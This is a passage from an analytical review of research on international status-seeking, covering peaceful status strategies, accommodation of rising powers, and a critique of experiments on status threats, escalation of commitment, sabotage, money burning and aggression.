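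In *Fears of Falling Short versus Anxieties of Decline* (2020), Krickovic and Zhang argue that whether a state is rising or declining affects how much risk it will take for status. They say existing theories cannot explain why Russia has sought status more aggressively than China. Their argument is plausible, but a comparison of two countries cannot establish it, because Russia and China also differ in their wealth, neighbours and leaders.

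### Peacekeepers and fighter jets

Small states provide many examples of peaceful status-seeking, several of which appear in *Novel Perspectives on Status in Global Politics* (Bilgic, Prys-Hansen and Hoffmann, 2025). Nepal has sent troops on peacekeeping missions, abolished the death penalty and supported gay and transgender rights, partly to win recognition. Thailand gained influence at the World Health Assembly by investing in a skilled delegation. Larger states do this too. India and China both used disaster relief after the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria to raise their status. Beaumont also cites work that attributes Norway's expensive foreign policy, including its humanitarian aid, to a desire for status.

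These cases show that peaceful methods are common, but not that states use them in place of war. Nepal, for example, lies between India and China and could hardly fight either. States may also have other motives, since the United Nations pays governments for the troops they lend. The cases are still relevant to Renshon's theory, because he finds a link between status deficits and conflict mainly among small states. If many small states with deficits send doctors and peacekeepers instead, a theory of status and war has to explain why the others fight.

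Some states seek status by buying impressive weapons. Johnson and Shreve (2023), in *Boys and Their Toys*, define "status symbol weapons" as expensive, conspicuous, attention-getting and exclusive. They include large ships, fighters and bombers, combat helicopters, tanks and air defence systems in this category. One example is the American F-104, a shiny fighter that Pakistan wanted and eventually got, even though an American ambassador called it "extremely costly, hard to fly, and prone to accidents".

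Johnson and Shreve compared regimes between 1965 and 1999. They ranked each state by its military power and by how central it was in the network of defence pacts, and treated the difference as a status deficit. They then measured what share of the weapons each state ordered were status symbols. After accounting for territorial threats, coup risk, wealth and allies' strength, they found that regimes with larger deficits devoted a larger share of their arms imports to status symbols. They report that the effect was strongest under personal dictators, who face few domestic limits and may take a slight to the country as a slight to themselves.

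The way the deficit is measured weakens this result, because buying weapons can itself create a deficit. Suppose a state ranks 40th in both military power and alliances, then buys bombers that lift it to 35th in military power. It now has a deficit of five places. A state with few allies may also need more heavy weapons to defend itself, although controlling for allies' strength should partly account for this.

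Johnson and Shreve believe that conflict is a last resort for states that want status, because importing arms is cheaper and less risky. That is reasonable for a single purchase, but a neighbour may respond by buying arms too. They mention that Ethiopia and Eritrea acquired similar aircraft in the late 1990s. The two countries were at war from 1998 to 2000, so status is unlikely to have been the only reason for acquiring them.

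### When a state is falling or slighted

Choi found that states losing diplomatic connections start more disputes, but recent work describes other responses to losing rank. Wu (2026), in *Status preservation vis-à-vis hegemonic misrecognition*, studies Canada and Denmark, whose ally, the United States, has questioned their sovereignty. President Trump said that Canada should become the fifty-first American state and that the United States should own Greenland, which is part of the Danish kingdom.

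Wu identifies four ways in which such states protect their status. They act and signal in keeping with the rank they claim, appeal to norms that the group shares, strengthen their position among other states, and give way selectively. Neither country could have fought the United States, so their restraint is unsurprising, and the study is more useful for showing that a slighted state can appeal to the rest of its group. If Canada's other allies continue to treat it as a sovereign equal, a refusal by even the most powerful government does less damage to Canada's status.

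*Political Polarization and Responses to Status Threats in Great Power Politics* (2026), a conference paper, argues that a great power in decline needs some political unity to reassert its status through achievement rather than retaliate against its rival. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, Democrats and Republicans agreed to pay for a space race. Today the parties are too divided to fund a comparable response to China's technological rise, which leaves only retaliation.

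The two cases differ in more than polarization. China is a far larger economic rival than the Soviet Union was, and the space race took place alongside a nuclear missile race. Jonathan Schulman's article in the collection edited by Bilgic and colleagues shows how closely the two races were connected in politics. In his 1960 campaign, John F. Kennedy presented space exploration as a test of American status, which increased the pressure on him to act once he was president. He also campaigned on a supposed "missile gap". Politicians can thus turn public worry about national rank into support for space exploration, but the same worry can also increase support for nuclear missiles.

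### Granting the rights of a rank

Established powers can also reduce the need for force by accepting a state's claim to status. In *Status, stratified rights, and accommodation in international relations* (2020), Ward explains that some rights, such as a veto in the Security Council, belong only to states of a certain rank. *Accommodation* is behaviour that signals to a state that its claim to such rights is valid. Praise at a summit is therefore a weak form of accommodation if the state still lacks the rights its hosts enjoy.

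Ward suggests three reasons why governments refuse to grant another state a right. They may be anxious about their own position, the right may conflict with some other interest, or granting it may undermine ideas that support the existing order at home or abroad. He studies how the United States refused to treat Japan as an equal in the decades before the Second World War.

At the Paris peace conference in 1919, Japan asked for a statement of racial equality in the charter of the League of Nations. Johnson and Shreve recount that the Allies blocked it, with the United States taking a leading part. The United States and Britain were also reluctant to let Japan take over Germany's special rights in the Chinese province of Shandong, but the final treaty allowed it. The Allies thus made a material concession while refusing to endorse racial equality. Ward's third reason explains this well, because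 a promise of racial equality would have challenged American immigration laws and racial segregation.

The next refusal, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, is harder to interpret. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Many Japanese officers took the ratio as an insult, but the United States had two oceans to defend and so had a strategic reason to want the larger fleet. Japan also kept to the treaty for over a decade, and it invaded Manchuria only in 1931, after the Depression had damaged its trade. The refusals probably helped Japanese hardliners, but they do not explain the timing of the war.

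Accommodation may reward threats. If a state wins a seat on a council by massing troops, others may copy it. Whether they do depends on how the expected value of threats compares with that of peaceful alternatives. Suppose a seat is worth 20 to a state. Peacekeeping costs 6 and wins the seat 70 per cent of the time, so its expected value is 0.7 × 20 − 6 = 8. Threats cost 8, including the risk of war, and win the seat half the time, so their expected value is 0.5 × 20 − 8 = 2. The state would send peacekeepers in this case because that has the higher expected value.

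If the council starts giving in to threats 90 per cent of the time, the value of a threat rises to 10 and the state makes threats instead. The worry is justified. But the state would also turn to threats if the council stopped rewarding peacekeepers, just as the government in the earlier example went to war once a space programme could no longer raise its rank. A council that wants to discourage threats should therefore resist them and also accept some peaceful claims to status.

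Governments often make both kinds of claim at once. Britain accommodated the United States in the 1890s partly in response to an American threat over Venezuela's border, and good relations followed. Clunan suggests that Britain may have given way because policing the Western Hemisphere mattered less to it than balancing power elsewhere. She also notes that the British saw Americans as fellow Anglo-Saxons, whereas Japan was an outsider both as a rising power and by race. Accommodation may work mainly between states that already have reasons to get along.

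Recognising some rights also harms other countries. In 2010, Larson and Shevchenko advised the United States to hold more strategic dialogues with Russia and to stop enlarging NATO into areas of historic Russian interest. Dialogues would have required little of anyone, but ending enlargement there would have recognised a Russian right to limit its neighbours' choice of allies, to the detriment of Ukraine and Georgia. Russia's later wars in Ukraine do not settle whether the advice was good, because the United States and its allies never fully followed it. NATO had already declared in 2008 that both countries would one day become members.

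### When peaceful routes are more likely

States have more peaceful ways to gain status when other states value achievement in several fields, such as medicine, aid and mediation as well as naval power. Success in the additional fields has to bring real esteem, however, and newcomers may struggle to earn it. Marina Duque argues in *The Making of International Status* that high-status states attract further recognition because of their status. If she is right, the states that already have high status may soon be the most esteemed in a new field too.

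Open membership should also help. In LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), Mukherjee contrasts the Security Council, which is closed to new veto-holding permanent members, with the International Monetary Fund, which ties votes to economic power. He expects a rising state to follow the rules of an open and fair institution even when some of them hurt its material interests. But open rules may work slowly. The Fund's members agreed in 2010 to give China and other rising economies more votes, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress delayed approving it.

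An experiment by Filip Boen and Norbert Vanbeselaere, which Clunan cites in Wohlforth and colleagues, gives this idea some support. They studied how people in a low-status group reacted after failing to enter a higher-status one. Participants generally preferred to act within the rules. Only talented participants who faced a completely closed group favoured breaking the rules together. Laboratory participants are only loosely comparable to rising powers, but the result suggests that even a small chance of entry may be enough to keep the most able outsiders within the rules.

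The achievements that a high-status club admires matter as much as whether it accepts new members. The Security Council's five permanent members are also the only five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so an ambitious government could easily conclude that nuclear weapons earn a permanent seat. Contributions such as better health care usually lack the clear public threshold that O'Neill linked to prestige, but published figures may partly make up for that. The United Nations regularly publishes how many peacekeepers each country supplies, and Nepal is often at or near the top of the list.

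## Experiments on status loss and persistence in losing conflicts

Peaceful routes to status matter most before a war begins. Once a government is losing a war, fear for its standing may make it harder to stop. In Levy and colleagues, Kathleen Powers gives the example of Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, whose decision to escalate Egypt's part in Yemen's civil war she calls a "crippling choice." *Escalation of commitment* means putting more resources into a failing course of action.

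The history of a losing war can't easily show whether fear of losing status made the leader persist, because leaders with that fear may also face stronger enemies or angrier voters. In an experiment, researchers can create that fear in randomly chosen people and compare them with the rest.

### The Island Game

Renshon (2015), in *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, ran an experiment of this kind at Harvard in the autumn of 2010. Seventy-seven participants were attending a programme for senior executives at the university's Kennedy School. Most were senior American civil servants or military officers around the rank of colonel. He compared them with 64 adults from the Boston area, matched as closely as possible for age, sex and education. The Boston adults received five dollars for turning up, but the officials received nothing because advisers had warned that so small a sum would insult them.

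Renshon wanted officials because they have more power than the students who take part in most experiments. Asking students to imagine themselves as leaders does not make up for this difference, because he and Joshua Kertzer had found that it only made them act more like themselves.

Each participant first spent several minutes writing about work. One group imagined a situation in which they might lose status in the eyes of their peers, and described how they would feel while worrying about the loss, before it happened. A second group imagined gaining status, and a third described a typical day. Everyone then rated how much status, respect, power and influence they had felt while writing. The combined score was lower for the group that wrote about losing status than for either of the other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other.

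The threatened group also differed from the typical-day group in how much they valued status. Renshon reports a p-value below 0.001 for this difference, but the test statistic printed beside it implies about 0.014, so one of the two is probably a misprint. The combined score is a larger problem because it includes power and influence. The essay may therefore have made people feel less powerful as well as lower in status, and Renshon goes on to treat power as a separate influence on their behaviour.

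The participants then played the Island Game. Each began with half of an island and 100 units of soldiers, worth ten cents apiece. On every turn they could stop and exchange their remaining units for money, or commit up to 15 units to an attack. An attack had a very small chance of capturing the whole island, which would win the player $200. It had a larger chance of taking a little territory, and this chance rose with the number of units committed. The computer then took its own turn. Renshon set the odds so that a player who continued always ended the round with less territory than before, and nobody won the prize.

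A player who attacked with 15 units every turn would run out in the seventh. Each full attack cost $1.50, so a player interested only in money should have made it if the chance of winning the $200 on that turn was above 0.75 per cent. A player who did not know the odds could reasonably try a turn or two. After several rounds of losing ground, another attack was harder to justify, because the units already spent could not be recovered. Renshon therefore used spending to measure escalation. This measure is slightly imprecise because it includes the first attack, which a player makes before any setback.

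### What the threat changed

On average, people who had written about losing status spent more than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore did not show that a status threat makes people in general escalate.

The effect of the threat depended on power. Renshon measured power by membership of the Harvard programme, by participants' reports of how many people they had managed over their careers and how powerful they felt in daily life, and by a score combining all three. People with less power spent more than people with more power when exposed to the threat, but power made no detectable difference to spending without it. This interaction between threat and power was significant on every measure, though only moderately so for programme membership. The agreement across measures adds only limited support, because they are closely correlated and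 come from the same people.

Each essay group had fewer than 50 people, which is few for detecting an interaction. If a sample divides evenly into a powerful half and a less powerful half, the estimated difference between the threat's effects on the two halves has twice the standard error of its estimated effect on the whole sample. Power was also not assigned at random. Renshon controlled for age, education, anxiety, mood and military service, but powerful people may differ in other ways. For example, a colonel's rank is official, so the thought of losing face with colleagues may have threatened the officers less than it threatened the Boston adults.

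Renshon's main estimates compare people who played the same number of rounds, in case some had kept going because they enjoyed the game. But this adjustment removes the refusal to quit, which is a large part of escalation. On average, the threat did not significantly change how many rounds people played, so the estimates may reflect heavier spending per turn more than a refusal to stop. Renshon also ran the analysis without the adjustment and without a few outliers who had played as many as 63 rounds. The pattern held, though the significance of some results changed, mainly for programme membership.

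### Protection or reversal

Renshon describes power as a buffer against the effects of a threat. He also suggests, more tentatively, that powerful people escalated less than usual when threatened. The first claim implies that a threat doesn't change how a powerful leader behaves, while the second implies that it makes the leader more careful.

A hypothetical example shows why the two are hard to tell apart. Suppose half the participants have little power and half have a lot, and everyone spends 40 units when not threatened.

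| Units spent | No threat | Threat, if power only protects | Threat, if it makes the powerful more careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low power | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| High power | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Renshon's evidence for the second account is that, among threatened people, those with little power spent more than the average for that group and those with a lot of power spent less. But this pattern appears in both threat columns, so it can't distinguish the two accounts. That requires comparing powerful people who were threatened with powerful people who were not. For that comparison, Renshon reports only that the threat did not significantly worsen powerful people's decisions, which fits either account. The small rise in average spending, if real, falls somewhere between what the two accounts predict.

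### Did leaders double down?

Renshon sometimes claims more than his experiment supports. In the article's abstract, he reports strong evidence that fear of losing status makes people more likely to "throw good money after bad". Later he writes that he identified a causal relationship between status concerns and escalation, and that power weakens it. He assigned the essays at random, so the experiment could in principle support a causal claim. But it supports an effect only among people with little power, and he found that effect by dividing the sample after the overall difference was not statistically significant. He did have a reason to divide it by power, since most theories of status and war give power some role.

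Powers writes in Levy and colleagues that "even elites doubled down" when thinking about status threats. The article does not support this, since threatened members of the Harvard programme spent slightly less than the average for all threatened participants, though the difference was not significant. Later in the same review, Powers more accurately writes that power protects people from status threats. The third chapter of Renshon's book, which shares the article's title, *Losing Face and Sinking Costs*, covers the same game and a second experiment. Its abstract identifies people with a strong preference for hierarchy, rather than elites, as those most affected.

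The officials' resistance may be the more important finding for the study of war. Renshon points out that an experiment on the Boston adults alone would have overestimated the effect. The officials are also only a rough guide to heads of government, who have far more power than a colonel and, on this evidence, might be even less affected.

### Why a threat might raise spending

Renshon proposes three explanations but does not test them against each other. The first is that people who fear losing status come to value it more, and so will give up more to protect it. Nathan Pettit and colleagues, who devised the essay task, had found that people do value status more under this threat. This could affect the Island Game only if players thought that losing the island would embarrass them. That is plausible, since Renshon recalls that they were fiercely competitive and kept asking one another afterwards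 who had won. But the officials, who were on a course together and so presumably had more reason than the Boston adults to expect that conversation, were the ones who spent less under threat. It is also unclear why a player worried about embarrassment would continue, when someone who stopped at once could boast of keeping the whole $10.

A second possibility is that the threat impairs thinking, because worry takes up attention that a player could have used to notice that the attacks were failing. This fits the interaction fairly well, because other experiments have found that people who feel powerless do worse at planning and memory tasks. But Renshon warns that thinking harder does not reliably reduce escalation.

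The third explanation comes from *prospect theory*, an account of how people choose under risk. People feel each additional loss less than the one before, so someone who has already lost $6 may prefer a tiny chance of $200 to the certainty of going home with $4. This could explain why anyone keeps playing, but every player was losing money, including those who had written about a typical day. To explain the difference between the groups, writing about status loss would have to create a further sense of loss that carried over into the game. The interaction fits this explanation too, since M. Ena Inesi found that powerful people are less sensitive to losses.

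Two simple additions to the experiment could help separate these explanations. A memory test right after the essay would show whether the threat impairs thinking, and a single lottery with no earlier investment would show whether the threat makes people take more risks in general.

In his 2012 dissertation, Renshon named negative emotions as a fourth mechanism, describing them as a key pathway from concern about status to poor judgement. By 2015 he listed emotions only as a possibility for later research. His theory of war relies on calculation, so if negative emotions drive escalation, the experiment fits Ward's and Barnhart's emphasis on anger better than his own theory.

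Even the first mechanism supports the calculating version only indirectly. Renshon chose a task unrelated to the status people had written about, so he could be sure the essay caused any difference. Players could not regain their colleagues' respect by spending another $1.50. The game therefore measures how much a worry about status affects an unrelated decision, while his theory concerns governments that fight because they expect to gain rank. The effect could be larger when the fight itself is about rank, but the experiment can't show that.

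### A preference for hierarchy

The book's second experiment used a hypothetical investment instead of the game. Renshon extended a well-known study of *sunk costs*, money already spent that can't be recovered, by adding a randomly assigned concern about status. He also measured *social dominance orientation*, how strongly a person prefers some groups to rank above others. People with a strong preference for hierarchy reacted most to the concern about status and were more likely to put more money into the failing investment.

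This result and the Island Game suggest that different people are at risk. Power seems to make people less sensitive to a threat, while a liking for hierarchy seems to make them more sensitive. A general or a prime minister may well have both, and neither experiment shows which effect would be stronger. Powers thinks Renshon could have used the result in his historical cases. She notes that he describes Kaiser Wilhelm II as almost pathologically fixated on personal prestige, and Anthony Eden in much the same way during the Suez crisis of 1956. She admits that these descriptions only hint at how either man would have scored on a questionnaire.

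The questionnaire score may change with circumstances. Morrison and colleagues (2009) describe a study of two Jewish sects in Israel, in which members of the higher-status sect scored higher on social dominance than members of the other, but only after the researcher drew attention to the difference in status. If thinking about status can change the score, researchers need to measure it before they introduce the threat, or they may mistake a reaction to the threat for a lasting trait.

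### From one player to a government

The essays threatened a person's own standing at work. Renshon uses social identity theory to connect this to a threat to the standing of a leader's country. He acknowledges that if leaders feel a threat to their country's standing less strongly than a threat to their own, his results overestimate the effect of a threat to the country alone.

Renshon's participants also played against a computer. He needed all of them to lose ground and did not want to lie to them, so he told them only that they would be interacting with "another player". Ferraz and Houf's auctions suggest that players who suspected a computer may have spent less than those who did not. A game against a computer also can't show whether people would harm a human rival to keep their own rank, which other experiments have studied.

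Renshon's experiment concerns persisting in a conflict rather than starting one, since every player found the island already divided and the fight under way. Players could cash in before their first attack, so a separate analysis of first turns might bear on the decision to start a conflict, but Renshon measures total spending.

It is also uncertain whether the spending reflects sunk costs. As part of a separate study, some players received instructions designed to make them more conscious of what they had already invested, but this had no effect on spending. Renshon thinks other parts of the instructions overshadowed it. Alternatively, many players may have been gambling on a large prize and giving little thought to their earlier losses.

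If the interaction with power carried over to states, weak states should react most strongly to a low rank, which is roughly what Renshon found in his data on disputes. He also suggests that rising powers such as China may hold back from seeking more status because their leaders feel strong. Imperial Germany was strong too, yet its leaders were obsessed with status, and he suggests that concerns about power may help explain why. This is possible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any strong state that seeks status can be said to have leaders who felt weak. Evidence of how powerful the leaders felt before they acted would avoid this problem.

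### Newer evidence on persistence

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Island Game, though researchers have retested older work on escalation. In a 1976 experiment, Barry Staw reported that people put more money into a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found only partial support for Staw's results. The conditions that produce escalation are therefore less settled than textbooks might suggest, even when status is not threatened.

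Umphres (2020) offers a reason to persist that Renshon's three explanations leave out. In four experiments and a replication, with 2,754 American adults in total, observers judged people who had to decide whether to continue with something. They rated people who escalated after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped, and this pattern also held when real money was at stake. The pattern reversed when there had been no earlier investment.

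If observers admire persistence, someone who fears losing status may have sensible reasons to continue a hopeless effort. The same could be true of a government whose public or allies dislike quitters. This would be a form of Renshon's first mechanism, and it could be tested, because it predicts that threatened players should spend more when others can watch them than when they play in private.

### Voters and national status

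A leader who is indifferent to rank may still persist because the public cares about it. In the working paper *International Status and National Pride*, Ward (2023) asked Americans to imagine or reflect on their country's place in the world. Those who considered a decline reported less pride in being American than those who considered a stable or rising position. This supports the assumption that people feel their country's status partly as their own, but it does not show that a decline would make them want to fight. Ward has argued elsewhere that a loss of status can weaken people's attachment to the state, and less attached citizens might be less willing to pay for a war.

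Powers and Renshon later worked together and found that the public punishes presidents for incidents that lower national status, according to Schulman's *Status Threat, Campaign Rhetoric, and US Foreign Policy* (2025). In a losing war, the prospect of this punishment could lead a president to withdraw early to limit the damage, or to fight on because admitting defeat would bring the punishment at once.

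Schulman studied what happens when politicians themselves talk about national decline. In the summer of 2023, 2,283 American adults read about an imaginary presidential candidate who supported improving either the armed forces or the country's technology. For half of them, the candidate also linked the issue to national decline. The candidate never promised anything, but the share of readers who thought the candidate had made a promise rose with talk of decline, from 49.2 to 57.3 per cent for the armed forces and from 42.5 to 48.6 per cent for technology. The effects on what people expected the candidate to achieve were smaller. Belief that the candidate would succeed in raising spending rose by two to three percentage points on each issue, but these increases were not statistically significant at the usual level.

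A second experiment, with 933 people, tested whether a leader could get out of such a commitment. Everyone read about a leader who had warned that the country was falling behind in technology. Some leaders then acted, while others did nothing and gave one of several excuses or none. Blaming the other party helped a little, as did claiming that the real problem lay in another field. Saying that the country should cooperate with its rivals instead of competing helped no more than giving no excuse. On a scale of strength from 0 to 100, leaders who had acted scored 41 points higher than leaders who had turned to cooperation.

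Lyndon Johnson tried something like the cooperative excuse in 1965, when he called it "a mistake to regard space exploration as a contest". Schulman's result suggests that voters punish such a retreat, and a leader who has presented a war as a test of national rank might find it equally hard to end. But every leader in the second experiment had talked about decline, so the experiment does not show how much of the penalty came from status. Voters may just dislike politicians who announce a problem and then do nothing. Comparing these leaders with others who broke an ordinary commitment and never mentioned rank would show how much harder it is to back out of a contest for status.

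## Experiments on ranking, sabotage and aggression

Unlike players of the Island Game, people in most laboratory tournaments have human rivals. But the winner also earns more, so a player who sabotages someone may only want the money. A cleaner test of status as a motive is to rank players without paying them for their rank.

### Sabotage without a prize

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) ran such a test with 585 students in Rennes and Lyon. Participants worked in groups of three, decoding numbers into letters for up to two minutes a round. Each received the equivalent of one euro a round regardless of output and could read a magazine instead of working. The groups changed after each of the ten rounds.

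In the baseline sessions, participants saw only their own scores. In other sessions they saw all three scores after each round, and each new group could see how often its members had previously finished first and last. Because new groups could see it, this record is closer to status than a private win over a stranger. Average output rose from 23.15 units in the baseline to 28.84 with rankings, although nobody earned anything by working harder.

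Some sessions added a second stage to each round. In the sabotage sessions, participants could pay five cents to remove one unit from another member's score, up to 20 units per person. This could lower the victim's rank but didn't affect their pay, and the victim never learned who did it. In separate sessions, participants could pay the same price to add units to their own scores. Half of these variants also displayed a gold medal for the person in first place and a donkey hat for the person in last.

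| Option | Share who paid in a given round | Share who paid at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 6.9% | 34.7% |
| Sabotage, with medals and donkey hats | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| Buying a higher score | 15.3% | 35.0% |
| Buying a higher score, with medals and donkey hats | 15.2% | 41.3% |

Without the medals and hats, those who sabotaged in a round spent an average of 20 cents on it, a fifth of their wage. Sabotage removed only about 0.4 units per person per round, but people also worked less when sabotage was possible. Output before subtracting sabotaged units averaged 25.51 units, 3.33 fewer than with rankings alone, so reduced effort caused nearly nine-tenths of the total loss.

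The choice of victims is good evidence that saboteurs wanted rank. They mainly targeted someone ranked just above them or tied with them, whereas people who simply enjoyed doing harm would have had no reason to be so selective. Some of the sabotage was revenge, since people who had lost units in one round were more likely to sabotage in the next, even though they could not identify the culprit and were usually in a different group by then. But revenge cannot explain the first act of sabotage.

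Participants may also have sabotaged others because the experimenters gave them the means. Charness and colleagues reply that they used neutral instructions and the choices followed a clear pattern. The pattern rules out random clicking, but participants who guessed that the study was about rank would also have known whom to target.

In further sessions, participants knew their rivals' scores only to within two units. If unclear rankings make conflict more likely, as Wohlforth argues, sabotage should have increased. In a given round, 17.5 per cent of participants committed sabotage, compared with 13.8 per cent when scores were exact, but the difference in sabotage was not statistically significant. This is a weak test of his argument, because everyone learned the final ranking at the end of the round.

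### Paying to make others poorer

People also pay to destroy one another's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, had 116 people at Warwick University play in groups of four. Players first won or lost money by betting. The two in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet also received larger stakes and a gift, so they had about £11 each on average, against £6 for the others. Everyone could then pay to destroy another player's money, at a price of 2p to 25p per £1, depending on the session. They could not keep any of what they destroyed.

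Of these players, 62.5 per cent destroyed some of the others' money, and the average player lost nearly half of their earnings. The price had no detectable effect on whether people destroyed money, but it did affect how much they destroyed, which averaged about £5.60 per person at prices up to 10p and £3.10 at 25p.

A desire for rank is only one possible motive. People may also feel *envy*, a dislike of others having more than they do, or *inequality aversion*, a dislike of gaps in either direction, or they may want to retaliate. Suppose four players hold £10, £8, £6 and £4, and the player with £6 can destroy £3 of another player's money. A player who wants rank will choose the one with £8, who then drops to £5 and falls behind. Envy and inequality aversion both favour choosing the player with £10, because that narrows the gap by the full £3. A player who wants revenge might choose the one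 with £4.

By this standard, the saboteurs in Charness and colleagues' experiment behaved like people who wanted rank. The Warwick result is more ambiguous. Most players who destroyed money took at least as much from the richest of the others as from the second richest, and at least as much from the second richest as from the third, which looks like a preference for equality. But players could take money from everyone, so a desire for rank could produce the same pattern. A player with £6 who wanted to overtake players with £8 and £10 would have to destroy more of the £10.

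Players who had received no gift destroyed money that others had been given more readily than money that others had won by betting. A pound counts the same towards rank wherever it came from, so this suggests that they were punishing an undeserved advantage. Players who had received gifts did not make the same distinction. Some of them seem to have expected an attack, and one wrote afterwards of having "fried them first".

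Zizzo (2000), in *Money Burning and Stealing in the Laboratory*, included a version of the game that reduced the incentive for this kind of pre-emptive revenge. Only one randomly chosen player's decisions took effect, so a player whose choices counted had nothing to fear from the others. The results were broadly similar, which suggests that fear of attack was not the main reason for the destruction.

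A concern for equality can produce the same behaviour. *Egalitarian motives in humans*, by Dawes, Fowler and colleagues, found that people paid to raise some players' incomes as well as to lower others', even when they had no cooperation to reward. Someone who pays to help a poorer player gives up part of their own lead, which is the opposite of what someone seeking rank would do. Money-burning experiments show that people will pay to harm those ahead of them, but they are therefore weaker evidence of a desire for rank than sabotage that leaves everyone's wages unchanged.

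### The fear of coming last

Kuziemko, Buell and colleagues (2013), in *Last-Place Aversion*, proposed that people particularly dislike being at the bottom of a ranking. In their first experiment, 84 people played in groups of six. The computer gave each player a different sum between $1.75 and $3.00, in steps of 25 cents. Players then chose between a certain gain of 13 cents and a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of winning 50 cents and a 25 per cent chance of losing $1. The lottery's expected value was 12.5 cents, almost the same as the certain gain.

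Winning the lottery could move the last-place player up in rank. Last-place players chose the lottery about 13 percentage points more often than higher-ranked players did. The higher-ranked players all chose it at roughly equal rates, so those in second place showed no special eagerness to be first.

A second experiment separated a dislike of last place from inequality aversion. Six players held $1, $2, $3, $4, $5 and $6, and each had to give an extra $2 to one of two others. The middle four chose between the players just above and just below them. If the player with $2 gave the money to the player with $1, that player would rise to $3 and the giver would fall to last place. Giving it to the player with $3 would keep the giver out of last place but widen the gap between rich and poor.

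Players gave to the poorer person about three-quarters of the time, but those in second-to-last place did so less than 60 per cent of the time. The choice never changed the giver's own money, and the researchers chose the sums so that a standard model of inequality aversion predicted the same choice at each of these ranks. With eight players, the difference shrank to about seven percentage points.

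Later attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. A large project published in *Science* in 2016 failed to reproduce the effect, according to FORRT's *Last-Place Aversion*, an entry in a database of replications. Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020), in *Last word not yet spoken*, also failed to find it using the original design. But when they kept each player's rank fixed between rounds instead of shuffling the ranks, they found both a particular dislike of last place and a more general dislike of being overtaken.

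Fixed ranks are closer to international politics, since states usually hold similar ranks from year to year. People may also need time to care about a rank assigned by a computer. Even so, one positive result from a modified design does not outweigh two failures. A dislike of being overtaken is more relevant to war than a dislike of last place, because the governments in the best-known cases feared becoming second-rate powers and were far from the bottom.

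### Insults and audiences

None of these experiments involved a threat of violence. Griskevicius, Tybur and colleagues (2009) came closer in *Aggress to Impress* by testing whether thinking about status makes people respond more aggressively to an insult. In their first experiment, 178 students each read one of three short stories and imagined themselves in it. In one story, they started a prestigious job where they would compete with two same-sex colleagues for promotion and a corner office. In another, they lost a wallet at home and found it again. The third story was about a romantic date.

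All participants then imagined that an acquaintance of their own sex had spilled a drink on them at a party and not apologised. On nine-point scales, they rated how likely they would be to respond with *direct aggression* (hitting, pushing, insulting or confronting the person) and *indirect aggression* (such as spreading gossip or excluding the person from a group). The status story increased direct aggression among men and indirect aggression among women, but had no detectable effect on men's indirect aggression or women's direct aggression.

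A second experiment, with 313 students, specified who saw the spill. The status story made men more directly aggressive whether the onlookers were men or women, but the romantic story did so only when the onlookers were men. This may be because the participants thought women would find aggression unattractive. The experiment did not compare a public insult with a private one, so it does not show that the men needed an audience.

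Across three experiments, the status story accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of the variation in men's direct aggression. The researchers used a statistical test that favours results in the direction they predicted. A conventional two-sided test of the story's effect on men in the second experiment would give a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The effect was stronger in the third experiment, which had 352 participants.

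The status story also offered a bonus to the winner and dismissal to one of the losers, and it made readers feel more competitive as well as keener on status, so its effects may not be due to status alone. The third experiment partly addresses this problem by adding a story about competing to keep a job during a recession. This story raised direct aggression among women, which the status story had not done, so competing for a livelihood and competing for status had different effects, at least among women. When the recession story gave the reader a spouse and a small child, it no longer raised direct aggression in either sex. The researchers suggest that a parent has more to lose in a fight.

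These measures all record what students said they would do. In a preliminary survey, 48 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women gave status or reputation as the main reason for their last face-to-face fight or argument with someone of their own sex. The examples given with that answer were being insulted and defending one's honour, so respondents who had wanted to look resolute could equally have chosen it.

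Two people can also escalate without caring about rank. *Men's impulsivity underpins gender differences in aggressive behaviour* describes pairs who took turns as aggressor and target, where the winner of each round chose how strong a blast the loser would receive. When one kept escalating, the other eventually matched it, then both eased off and the cycle began again. The average swing was small, but because retaliation can cause escalation, an experiment on status and aggression needs to separate a first attack from a reply.

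### Testosterone

Some researchers think that testosterone, which people often associate with aggression, encourages whatever behaviour brings status. Dreher, Dunne and colleagues tested this idea in 2016 by injecting 40 young men with either testosterone or a placebo, without telling them which. The men then received offers to divide a sum of money. After accepting or rejecting an offer, they could pay to punish or reward the person who had made it.

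The men who had received testosterone were more likely to punish, and higher levels of the hormone were associated with more punishment of unfair offers. But these men also rewarded generous offers more often and gave larger rewards. Hostility alone would not explain the increase in rewards. *Status Relevant Social Context, Group Membership, and Finger Length Ratio* (Isbell, 2017) similarly treats rejecting an unfair offer as a way of seeking status that depends on social norms.

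A simpler explanation is that testosterone makes men repay both generosity and unfairness more strongly. The game did not rank players, so it cannot separate this explanation from a desire for status. The study is also small, and it shows at most that the biology of status-seeking need not favour violence.

### Collisions in Formula One

Motor racing ranks drivers publicly and exposes them to much greater danger than students face in a laboratory. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, summarises a study of the Formula One championship from 1970 to 2014. The researchers examined 193,395 pairings of drivers, of which 506 (about one in 380) ended in a collision that put at least one driver out of the race. Collisions were more likely between drivers of similar status, meaning those who tended to beat, and lose to, the same rivals.

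Such drivers might collide more often only because they race closer together. The researchers tested for this and concluded that the pattern was not merely a matter of competing for official position, or of hostile drivers happening to be near each other on the track. The link was also strongest among drivers of similar age, among strong performers, in stable hierarchies and in safe conditions. Nearness alone would not obviously explain why age matters. But well-matched drivers may spend longer side by side, with more chances to make a mistake, and this is harder to rule out.

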